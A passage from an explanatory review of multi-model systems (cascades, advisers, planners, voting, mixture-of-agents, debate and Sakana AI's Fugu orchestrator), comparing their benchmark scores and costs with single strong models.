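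Beating random mixing is much easier than beating Opus, because random mixing always scores between the two models. Chen claims that when the required accuracy lies between the models' scores, the cascade can reach it for less money per correct answer than Opus alone.

With a perfect signal of when GPT-5-nano is wrong, a cascade could reach 85% accuracy by sending only 11% of questions to Opus, compared with 59% for random mixing. The 11% figure assumes that Opus does as well on GPT-5-nano's mistakes as on other questions, which is too optimistic. Under the same assumption, escalating every mistake would give 98% accuracy, but even an oracle choosing among 15 models reached only 96.7% on Chen's mix of four easier benchmarks, where Opus had a similar score.

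The weak model can also be trained to decide when to escalate. In *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters either to answer directly or to call stronger models, including GPT-5. During training, a wrong answer earned no reward, and a right answer earned more if it cost less. The researchers, too, describe the main benefit as lower cost at a comparable success rate.

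### A weak model with a strong adviser

A cascade replaces the weak model's whole answer. On a long task, the weak model can instead keep working and call a stronger one for advice at difficult points.

Anthropic sells this arrangement as a feature for developers. According to the feature's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the working model (the executor) decides when to ask for help. The adviser then receives the full record of the task so far, including tool results, and typically writes 400 to 700 tokens of advice. It cannot use tools, and the executor does the remaining work.

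Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) gives results from April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the adviser:

- **Sonnet 4.6** scored 2.7 points higher with advice than alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in nine programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. The two runs also differed in their reasoning settings and instructions, so the adviser may not account for the whole difference.
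- **Haiku 4.5** rose from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It still scored 29% lower than Sonnet 4.6 working alone.

Both pairs beat their weak member. The announcement gives no scores for Opus alone, so it doesn't show whether either pair beat the strong one. In later Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, Sonnet 5 with advice from Claude Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro, at 63% of the cost. This pair scored below its strong member, which fits the documentation's description, "close to advisor-solo quality".

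Sowietzki and colleagues tested whether the timing of advice matters, using the same two Gemini models as in their cascade tests. Their system, ARIA, leaves both models unchanged and adds a small controller that decides when Flash should consult Pro. The controller considers only three things:

- how far the task has progressed (four stages)
- whether the latest output contains an error, contains none, or does not exist yet
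- whether Flash has already received advice

These give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 situations. During training, the controller tries both consulting and not consulting in different situations, and scores each choice by whether the task eventually succeeds, minus a penalty for each consultation. It then picks the option with the higher average score in each situation. After training, it chose to consult in only four to nine of the 24.

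| Arrangement | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Advice at random points | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Advice at every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Advice at fixed points, following Anthropic's guidance | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| ARIA | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Pro alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

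Every arrangement beat Flash alone, but none beat Pro alone. ARIA cost 35% to 48% as much as Pro. On software repairs, it scored 20 points higher than advice given at random points with a similar number of consultations, so timing mattered there. Raising the limit to ten consultations increased the score for advice at every opportunity to 54.7%, still seven points below Pro.

When the system's coordinating agent decided whether to request help, it requested help about once every two tasks, mostly near the end. It scored 29.3% on software repairs. This resembles the confidence problem in cascades, since the system has to detect a mistake before it can request help.

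Good advice also has no effect if the executor does not act on it. This was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's failures on software repairs. Human reviewers confirmed that in such cases Flash had received relevant advice but had not acted on it. This problem does not arise when Pro works alone.

Results in Anthropic's tests were similarly sensitive to timing. A reminder to consult the adviser early raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about seven points. On tasks where the executor would normally wait until its seventh step or later to consult it, the same reminder coincided with a drop of three to four points, possibly because the adviser had too little information that early.

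### A weak adviser for a strong model

Anthropic's tool requires the adviser to be at least as capable as the executor. A weaker model can also advise a stronger one, and this arrangement produced the one clear gain over a strong model in these collaboration tests. According to the newsletter Daily Dose of Data Science, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to write advice for GPT-5 on a tax-filing benchmark. GPT-5 scored 31.2% alone and 53.6% with the advice.

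The small model was rewarded for advice that improved GPT-5's results, so it could learn which mistakes GPT-5 tended to make on these forms and how to prevent them. GPT-5 had no such training on the task. The small model probably did not know more about tax in general. A fair test of the pair would also measure GPT-5 with written tips drawn from the same training examples. Still, GPT-5's score without advice understated what it could do with the right advice.

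The gain may also be specific to the task. On software tasks, a trained adviser cut the steps Gemini 3 Pro needed from 31.7 to 26.3, but the share of problems it solved stayed the same.

### A strong planner with a weak executor

A strong model can also write a plan once and leave the rest to a weaker one. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) defines a version for programming in which the planner writes a plan from the problem, and the coder receives both the problem and the plan. The coder can therefore depart from a plan that looks wrong, but it can also fail to follow a good one.

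Sowietzki and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which Pro advised Flash only at the start. The pair scored 24.0% on software repairs, six points above Flash alone and 38 points below Pro. On command-line tasks it also scored 24.0%, less than three points above Flash. On customer service tasks it scored 70.0%, slightly below Flash alone.

Anthropic had better results when the strong model also delegated the work. The Decoder reports that Fable 5, directing several Sonnet 5 workers, reached 96% of the score Fable 5 gets alone on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost, so the combination again saved money but lost a little quality.

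In theory, two models that divide a task can do far better than either alone when one is better at planning and the other at execution. In these pairs, the strong model was probably better at both, so giving the execution to the weak one could save money but was unlikely to raise the score.

Models often fail to follow plans even when they write the plans themselves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined agents that wrote a plan and then worked through the task step by step. On three benchmarks, only 22% to 45% of runs kept to the structure of the plan, and the share was lower for longer plans. Abandoning a plan does not always cause failure, since the plan may be bad, but a planner cannot improve a result much if the executor abandons the plan halfway.

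The order in which models contribute can also matter. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of models had to agree on a route through a maze. OpenAI's o3 did worse with a weaker partner than with a copy of itself, even though it could veto bad moves. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one example where GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its partner's style and did not try to establish a shared map, although it had done so with a copy of itself.

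### Review by another model

In review, one model comments on another's work after it is done, rather than planning it beforehand. The survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025) describes pairing a coder with a reviewer as one of two standard designs for a team of two models. The coder writes a program, the reviewer suggests changes, and the coder revises the program.

Review helps if it leads to more repairs than new errors. Suppose a coder gets 80 of 100 programs right. The reviewer objects to 12 of the 20 faulty programs, and the coder repairs 7 of them. The reviewer also objects to 10 of the correct programs, and the coder breaks 3 of them while trying to improve them. The pair then gets 84 right. If the reviewer could have written 90 correct programs by itself, the pair does better than the coder alone but worse than the reviewer alone.

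On software repairs, more than half of ARIA's consultations came just before Flash delivered its work, so the results are partly a test of review. When Flash worked alone, 86% of its failures were mainly failures to check the result properly. With ARIA, that share fell to 34%. But Flash ignored the advice in 36% to 40% of these late consultations, more often than at any other stage, and the pair still scored 14 points below Pro.

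Some developers have one company's model review code from another's, hoping that the reviewer will catch mistakes the coder would miss. The tests with a strong adviser cannot show whether this works, because each pair came from a single company. GPT-5's small adviser came from a different company, but it gave advice before GPT-5 answered and did not review finished work. Chen's finding that errors overlap almost as much between developers as within one suggests that using a different company's model does not by itself make errors much more independent. But that finding concerns answers to test questions, and a model may notice a mistake in someone else's code that it would have made itself. A direct test would compare the mixed pair with the stronger model reviewing its own code, with the same budget for both.

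## Controlled tests of voting and of merging several answers into one

Systems that merge several models' answers often beat a single answer from their best member. But when researchers gave the best member the same number of attempts, most of this advantage disappeared, and weaker members often lowered the merged system's score.

### Majority votes

Before counting votes, an operator extracts each member's final answer and treats equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. In an unweighted vote, every member's answer counts equally, however accurate that member is.

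Chen tested unweighted voting in all 455 possible groups of three drawn from 15 models available in mid-2026. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the mix of four easier benchmarks. The vote still scored lower on average in both cases when Chen left out each model in turn. On MMLU-Pro, groups whose errors overlapped less seemed to do better, but this trend was not statistically significant.

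A second trial was limited to six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Chen compared an ensemble of three answers from different models in this group with three answers from the best one. The mixed ensemble scored 2.7 points higher on average, and its lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of dividing the samples. These 60 results reuse the same answers, so they are not independent confirmations. On MATH-500 the lead was 2.0 points and not significant, and Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting but not established.

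The two trials' results are compatible because the trials used different groups of models and different baselines. The first included every combination of strong and weak models, so two weak members could often outvote a strong one. If errors were independent, adding two partners as accurate as each other would improve on an 86.5% model only when each partner scored above about 72%. All six models in the second trial exceeded this threshold, but it is only a rough guide because real errors overlap.

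The second trial also compared the mixture with several answers from the best model, and those answers tended to share mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models. If every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a second answer from the same model is wrong in 84% of the cases where the first is wrong. An answer from a different model is wrong in only 54% of them, so it is more likely to correct the mistake.

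### Ranking answers and fusing the best

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, combined 11 open models that were popular at the time. Vicuna gave the best answer more often than any other model, but on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. The system has three steps:

1. All 11 models answer the instruction.
2. A small trained model reads the instruction with two of the answers and scores how much better one is than the other. It does this for all 55 pairs, in both orders because the order can affect the score. The system adds up each answer's margins and ranks the answers.
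3. Another model, with 3 billion parameters, reads the instruction and the top three answers and writes a new one.

ChatGPT judged the results. LLM-Blender had an average rank of 3.2 among the 12 systems, compared with 3.90 for the best single model. Its answer was among the top three on 69% of instructions, against 53% for Vicuna.

Some of this gain may have come from training rather than from combining answers. Jiang and colleagues trained the fusing model to reproduce reference answers, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written 93% of the answers in their dataset. The fusing model may therefore have learned to write in a style that ChatGPT preferred. The best single model also had only one attempt, while LLM-Blender used eleven.

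### Mixture-of-agents

A year later, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained ranker and fuser with instructions alone. In the first layer, six open models each answer the question. In the second, the same six models each receive the question and all six drafts, with instructions to combine the drafts into one good reply, to bear in mind that some may be biased or wrong, and not to simply copy them. In the third, one model, Qwen1.5-110B, merges the second-layer replies into the final answer. Each question takes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls.

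They tested the system mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with one from GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted so that longer replies gain no advantage. The mixture scored 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4o at 57.5% and its own best member, WizardLM, at 51.3%. On MT-Bench, another set of requests graded by GPT-4, it scored 9.25 out of 10, above all its members but slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

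Wang and colleagues also tested whether the variety of models mattered. In a two-layer version, six drafts from six different models scored 61.3% after merging, while six drafts from a single model scored 56.7%. They concluded that different models contribute more than repeated answers from one, but their other results show that this was too general. The 56.7% matches their result for six drafts from Qwen1.5-110B. Six drafts from WizardLM, merged by the same model as the others, scored 63.8%, higher than the mixture.

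### Repeated answers from the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. Its method, Self-MoA, takes several answers from the best model and merges them with the same instruction that mixture-of-agents uses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Self-MoA scored 65.7% when Qwen1.5-110B merged six answers from WizardLM. A two-layer mixture of six models scored 59.1% with the same number of calls. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, so both systems beat the best member, but the mixture gained less than half as much as Self-MoA.

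A mixture might do better when its members have different specialities. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this with a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, each with a clear lead in its own field. They tried 13 ways of dividing six drafts among the three models. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| System | MMLU (general knowledge) | CRUX (reasoning about code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
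| Best single model for the task | 66.16 | 49.51 | 69.57 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Self-MoA, merged by the general model | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |
| Self-MoA, merged by the task's best model | 69.01 | 52.62 | 69.80 |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixture scored lower than a single answer from the specialist. Self-MoA scored higher than every mixture on all three tasks, but it had an advantage because the right specialist for each task was already known.

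They removed this advantage by averaging the three tasks and requiring Self-MoA to use one model throughout. The coding model, which had the highest average, scored 54.74% alone and 59.69% with Self-MoA. The best mixture scored 60.04%, beating Self-MoA by 0.35 points, and one other mixture beat it by 0.17. Combining repeated answers from one model therefore gave about 93% of the best mixture's gain over a single answer. The remaining lead may be partly luck, because the best mixture was picked from 13.

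Li, Lin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Adding different models makes the drafts more varied, but it usually also lowers their average accuracy. They measured about 70 sets of drafts on each task and fitted the equation

merged accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ,

where quality is the average accuracy of the models behind the drafts and diversity is the effective number of distinct answers among them. Both are on scales where one unit is a typical difference between sets (one standard deviation).

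| Task | α (quality) | β (diversity) | α / β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 3.2 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 1.7 |

Both coefficients are positive, so more diversity helps if quality stays the same. But on CRUX, if changing the members lowered quality by one unit, diversity would have to rise by more than three units to offset the loss. The equation accounts for 69% to 77% of the variation between sets. It describes small models from 2024, and the coefficients may differ for newer ones.

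*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) made the comparison stricter by matching tokens instead of calls. A merging model has to read all the drafts, which uses tokens that could have gone toward generating more answers. On 250 MMLU-Pro questions, a two-layer mixture-of-agents built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8) below a vote among separate answers from the same model when both used the same number of tokens. The test used only one small model, so it shows the disadvantage of merging but not the effect of mixing different models.

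### Ten open models against Gemini 3 Pro

The most prominent recent claim for fusion comes from Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their system, JiSi, combines ten large open models, mostly from DeepSeek and Qwen. It uses a bank of past questions with every model's graded answers, and handles a new question in four steps:

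1. It finds similar questions in the bank and has the models with the best records on them answer the new one.
2. It compares the new answers, and their lengths, with the recorded ones and drops past questions that look similar but are not. For example, a proof that every large even number is the sum of two primes is far harder than a proof that it is the sum of two odd numbers, although the two requests are worded almost identically.
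3. It scores the models again on the remaining questions and keeps only those close to the top.
4. If one model is left, JiSi returns its answer. Otherwise, a merging model, chosen for its record on the wider set of similar questions, writes the final answer from those that remain.

JiSi averaged 72.15% over nine benchmarks at a cost of $63, compared with 71.00% and $135 for Gemini 3 Pro. The plain-language summary in the ICML listing of *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* presents this as proof that collective intelligence is an effective route to more general AI.

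But Gemini 3 Pro was not in the pool, so its score doesn't show how much JiSi gained by combining models. The table adds JiSi's best single member, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the best member for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | JiSi | Gemini 3 Pro | Best single member | Best member for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 94.44 | 94.44 | 94.44 | 94.44 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 88.44 | 74.55 | 55.33 | 77.78 |
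| GPQA (science) | 86.67 | 91.67 | 83.33 | 88.33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.62 | 33.02 | 27.16 | 27.16 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.27 | 89.59 | 86.75 | 86.75 |
| LiveMathBench | 81.08 | 78.38 | 75.68 | 78.38 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.78 | 89.33 | 87.44 | 87.44 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 53.70 | 70.03 | 39.52 | 54.01 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 41.33 | 18.00 | 40.67 | 40.67 |
| **Average** | **72.15** | **71.00** | **65.59** | **70.55** |

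The lead over Gemini 3 Pro depends on the software repair benchmark. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro leads 77.6% to 76.0%. For the repairs, Tang and colleagues gave each model all the material at once and allowed only one response, whereas a programmer using these models would let them run code and try again.

JiSi beat its best single member, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, by 6.6 points. About 80% of this gain came from ArenaHard and SimpleQA, where that model was weak and other members were much stronger, so a router could have obtained much of it. JiSi's own routing component, which returns one model's answer without merging, averaged 69.68%, and merging added another 2.5 points.

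On average, JiSi scores 1.6 points higher than the best member for each benchmark. Choosing one member per benchmark could at most match those best scores, so the lead is some evidence that merging produced better answers than choosing a model by task type. But most of the lead comes from ArenaHard, which another language model grades. Without ArenaHard, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points. On LiveMathBench, JiSi's lead of 81.08% to 78.38% is a difference of one problem out of 37.

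Simpler methods did worse with the same ten models:

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Vote among all ten models | 61.69 |
| Vote among the three best for each benchmark | 64.64 |
| Self-MoA | 66.52 |
| Mixture-of-agents with the three best for each benchmark | 67.58 |
| Four answers from the best model for each benchmark, combined by agreement | 70.66 |
| JiSi | 72.15 |

Here mixture-of-agents beat Self-MoA, the reverse of the earlier result. Self-MoA lost mainly because of the software repairs, where it scored 10% against the mixture's 33%, but it scored higher on most other benchmarks. JiSi's closest competitor was the method that took four answers from one model, at about the same cost. Tang and colleagues object that this method requires a label showing which benchmark each question comes from. JiSi gets no such label, but its bank contains questions from the same nine benchmarks,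 so it can often find close matches.

### Merging before there is an answer

Models can also share information while they are still working. In *Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025), a router selects several models and picks one of them to write the answer. At several points during the calculation, small trained connectors translate the other models' internal states into a common form that the writing model can use. The method requires access to each model's internals, so it cannot include models available only through an online service.

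With seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the system averaged 60.53% on five benchmarks, against 54.56% for its best member. That is a gain of 6.0 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 10.95%. Choosing the best member for each benchmark would have given 58.7%, and the Avengers router scored 60.30%, so sharing internal states added little beyond routing. On three benchmarks that Fein-Ashley and colleagues did not use for training, the system led its best member by 4.0 points and Avengers by 1.4.

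### Debating teams

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After a few rounds, the system usually takes a vote. When models debate a disputed electricity bill, one that forgot the discount could correct its total after reading another's calculation, but one with the right total might also abandon it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of this exchange. In each round, a wrong member becomes right with probability u, and a right one becomes wrong with probability v. If a share p of the members is right, the expected change in one round is

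(1 − p)u − pv.

Accuracy therefore moves towards u / (u + v), which is 75% when u = 30% and v = 10%. With these same values, a weaker group that starts at 60% improves, while a stronger one that starts at 85% gets worse. This is a simplification, because the real probabilities depend on how many other members agree.

Several experiments have measured how often models give up correct answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared copies of one model that debated each other with copies that revised their answers alone. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Ministral abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after seeing the other copies' reasoning. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

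In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, Qwen3-4B alone was right 87.81% of the time. A debate between it and two weaker Qwen models scored 84.52%. A debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, slightly lower than one copy alone. When those copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases.

Majorities have a particularly strong effect. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time when it started in a wrong majority, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These corrections contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other change of answer.

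Debate can also make errors more alike, which weakens the final vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. After debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. The three-round debate took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, because the copies had to read one another's messages. Debate scored 56.7% and a vote among separate answers scored 58.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

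The same paper compiled results from nine earlier studies of communicating teams. On average, the teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that used several samples or a matched budget, and they did not beat those baselines in 74% of comparisons. Of 123 apparent gains over a single answer, 53 disappeared when the baseline was allowed several answers. The average does not represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about such teams.

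### How a team dilutes its expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams of four models without assigned roles. The models discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams included models of different strengths from Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures are percent accuracy on 100 problems per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best member alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
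|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The paper reports losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the oracle in the last column, not the team's best member. The team trailed its best member by only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks, and with 100 problems, differences that small could easily be chance. The 10.5-point loss on MATH-500 is much harder to attribute to chance.

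When the researchers told the team which member was the expert on each problem, the team beat its best member on four of the five benchmarks. A deployed team could not get this hint, because the researchers identified the expert from the graded answers. Even with the hint, the team scored below the oracle.

In a second set of tests, teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two older and cheaper models, ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the Moon. One member, the expert, received the official ranking and the reasons for it. Even when the others knew who the expert was, the team's error was 59% higher than the expert's on the shipwreck task and 82% higher on the Moon task. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human teams reliably match their expert in this situation.

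The transcripts suggest that the other members treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and looked for a compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another member proposed moving it up part of the way. Errors were larger in teams that compromised more and smaller in teams that deferred to the expert.

Simple averaging illustrates why larger teams did worse. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 12th and every other member ranks it 4th. The average is 8th for a team of two, 6th for a team of four and 5th for a team of eight, so the error grows from four places to seven. Averaging also limits the damage from a bad member. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking, the results hardly changed.

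Models in a team can also fail to share information. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four options. All were given facts that favoured a wrong option, and each was also given some private facts that favoured the right one. Debate led to the right choice only 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing, while a single copy with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. All five copies mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the debates.

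### When merging helps

In the mixture-of-agents results, it matters most that the models are similar in quality. After merging 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, Li, Lin and colleagues added answers from a second model. Adding Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised the score by around 2%, while adding a coding model that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%. But a mixture of similarly accurate models can still score lower than one of its models alone. Merging six drafts split equally between Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.73%, while merging six drafts from Llama alone scored 71.27%.

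The members also need to make different errors, and the benefit varies greatly between tasks. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed teams of four or more agents beat teams of the same size built from the best single model on formal logic problems. The lead reached 14.28 points with eight agents, even though the single-model teams used varied instructions, which is strong evidence for mixing on that task. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, the error correlation fell by 0.175 but the vote improved by only 0.3 points.

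Finally, the merging model must be able to recognise a good answer. Wang and colleagues gave the same six models' drafts to different mergers, and the AlpacaEval score ranged from 41.5% with dbrx-instruct to 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B. WizardLM was the best source of drafts but scored only 52.9% as a merger. In the test with specialised models, the general model merged six answers from the mathematics specialist and scored about a point lower than a single answer from the specialist.

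Removing poor drafts makes merging easier. On hard questions, JiSi's filter raised the share of correct answers among the drafts from 22% to 31%. An outside check can help even more. In the simple model of debate, with u = 30% and v = 10%, a checker that blocked nine out of ten harmful changes would reduce v to 1%, and accuracy would approach 97% instead of 75%.

Mathematical research offers such checks. *EULER* (2026) describes a system that searches for solutions and verifies them. Under equal limits on tokens, tools and computing cost, a single agent solved 9.6 problems on average, a team of copies of one model solved 11.1, and a team of three different models solved 12.8. In ten of the 13 verified solutions, one model took over from another, often to verify an idea the first had proposed. The models also rejected nine of one another's ideas before the system began a deep search. If 9.6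 is an average across the three models, the best of them alone may have come closer to the mixed team.

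## Tests of systems that switch models during a task

Voting and merging combine finished answers, while an orchestrator divides the task among the members. Its final answer can build on several members' work, so it can be right even when every member would be wrong working alone.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo that has sold an orchestrator called Fugu since June 2026. The stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, averaged about 1.5 points higher than the best member for each benchmark when the members ran at full reasoning effort. Some of that lead probably comes from taking extra steps, which a single model could also do.

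### How Fugu chooses and instructs models

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a system. The faster one, called Fugu, uses a language model only to choose which member writes the reply or takes the next action. As this model reads the conversation so far, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A small added layer turns these numbers into a score for each member, and Fugu uses the scores to pick one.

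Fugu is therefore a router within a single turn. But it chooses again at every turn, so different members can work on the same long task. In one command-line task, GPT-5.5 prepared the files and began merging two versions of a program. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved it.

Fugu-Ultra, the slower version, writes a plan of up to five steps before any member starts. Each step names a subtask, the member that will do it, and the earlier outputs that this member may see. For the disputed electricity bill, a plan might look like this:

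| Step | Subtask | Member | Earlier outputs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the readings and charges from the scanned bill | Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| 2 | Calculate the correct charge | GPT-5.5 | step 1 |
| 3 | Calculate the correct charge | Claude Opus 4.8 | step 1 |
| 4 | Find the reason for any difference and write the reply | GPT-5.5 | steps 1 to 3 |

Opus cannot see step 2, so its calculation is an independent check. Sakana AI uses the term "orchestration collapse" for what happens when the first member to use the tools sets a direction and the others follow it. To prevent this, members working within a plan see one another's work only through the listed outputs. When the user sends another message and Fugu-Ultra writes a new plan, every member can see the tool results from earlier plans, so it doesn't have to repeat those tool calls.

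### How Sakana AI trained them

Fugu builds on TRINITY, and Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor. Sakana AI presented both research systems at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a coordinator with only 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, the coordinator picks one of seven models and assigns it one of three roles. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the current solution or asks for a revision. The task ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns. Training adjusts fewer than 20,000 numbers. These are the weights of a layer added to the coordinator, 1,024 for each of the ten options (seven models and three roles), and some values inside the coordinator itself.

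They trained these numbers with an evolutionary method. Each round creates about 32 randomly altered copies of the current numbers, tries each copy 16 times, and averages the most successful copies to produce the numbers for the next round. The method needs only a record of which attempts succeeded. It reached 61.5% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for a standard reinforcement-learning method, which estimates how each number contributed to success.

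Fugu drops the three roles and adds an earlier training stage. Every member attempts each training question several times, and the average results become a target for how often Fugu should pick each member:

target(j) = exp(rⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ / τ),

where rⱼ is member j's average result and τ controls how strongly the target favours the best member. If three members succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and τ is 0.3, the targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. This preserves more information than labelling the first member as best, particularly when two members are almost equally good.

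Sakana AI then used evolution on long coding tasks with real tools. Some models that planned well were less reliable at editing files or responding to errors, a weakness that their answers to single questions would not have shown.

The Conductor learns to write plans. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, started from a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 960 problems. For each problem, it wrote 64 plans, and the members carried them all out. A plan scored 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the software could not read the plan. Training then made a plan more or less likely according to

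(score − average score of the 64 plans) / (standard deviation of the 64 scores).

If 16 of the plans succeed and 48 give wrong answers, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so each successful plan gets +1.73 and each unsuccessful one gets −0.58. The Conductor's input identifies the models only by number and doesn't describe their strengths.

Training the planner made a large difference. Nielsen and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the plans, with the three strongest models as members. This system averaged 70.0% on four benchmarks, below the 72.2% that GPT-5 scores alone. The trained Conductor averaged 75.6%.

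### Fugu's benchmark results

The table shows scores, in percent, for both versions and the three members that Sakana AI names. The last column gives Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best of those three.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | +3.9 |
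| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | +2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | +0.2 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | +2.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | +1.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | −0.2 |
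| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | −1.0 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | −1.2 |
| **Average** | **74.4** | **71.9** | **70.2** | **67.5** | **70.5** | **+1.5** |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best named member on seven benchmarks, ties on one and loses on three. Its average is 3.9 points above that of GPT-5.5, the best single model, but only 1.5 points above what an operator would get by choosing the best member for each benchmark. Most of its lead comes from programming and software tasks.

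The faster Fugu averages 1.4 points more than GPT-5.5 and 0.9 less than the best member for each benchmark. It does worst on SWE-Bench Pro, where letting it choose the model scores ten points lower than sending every repair to Opus 4.8.

### How fair the comparison is

Sakana AI did not run most of the member models itself, so differences in set-up may make a lead look larger or smaller than it is.

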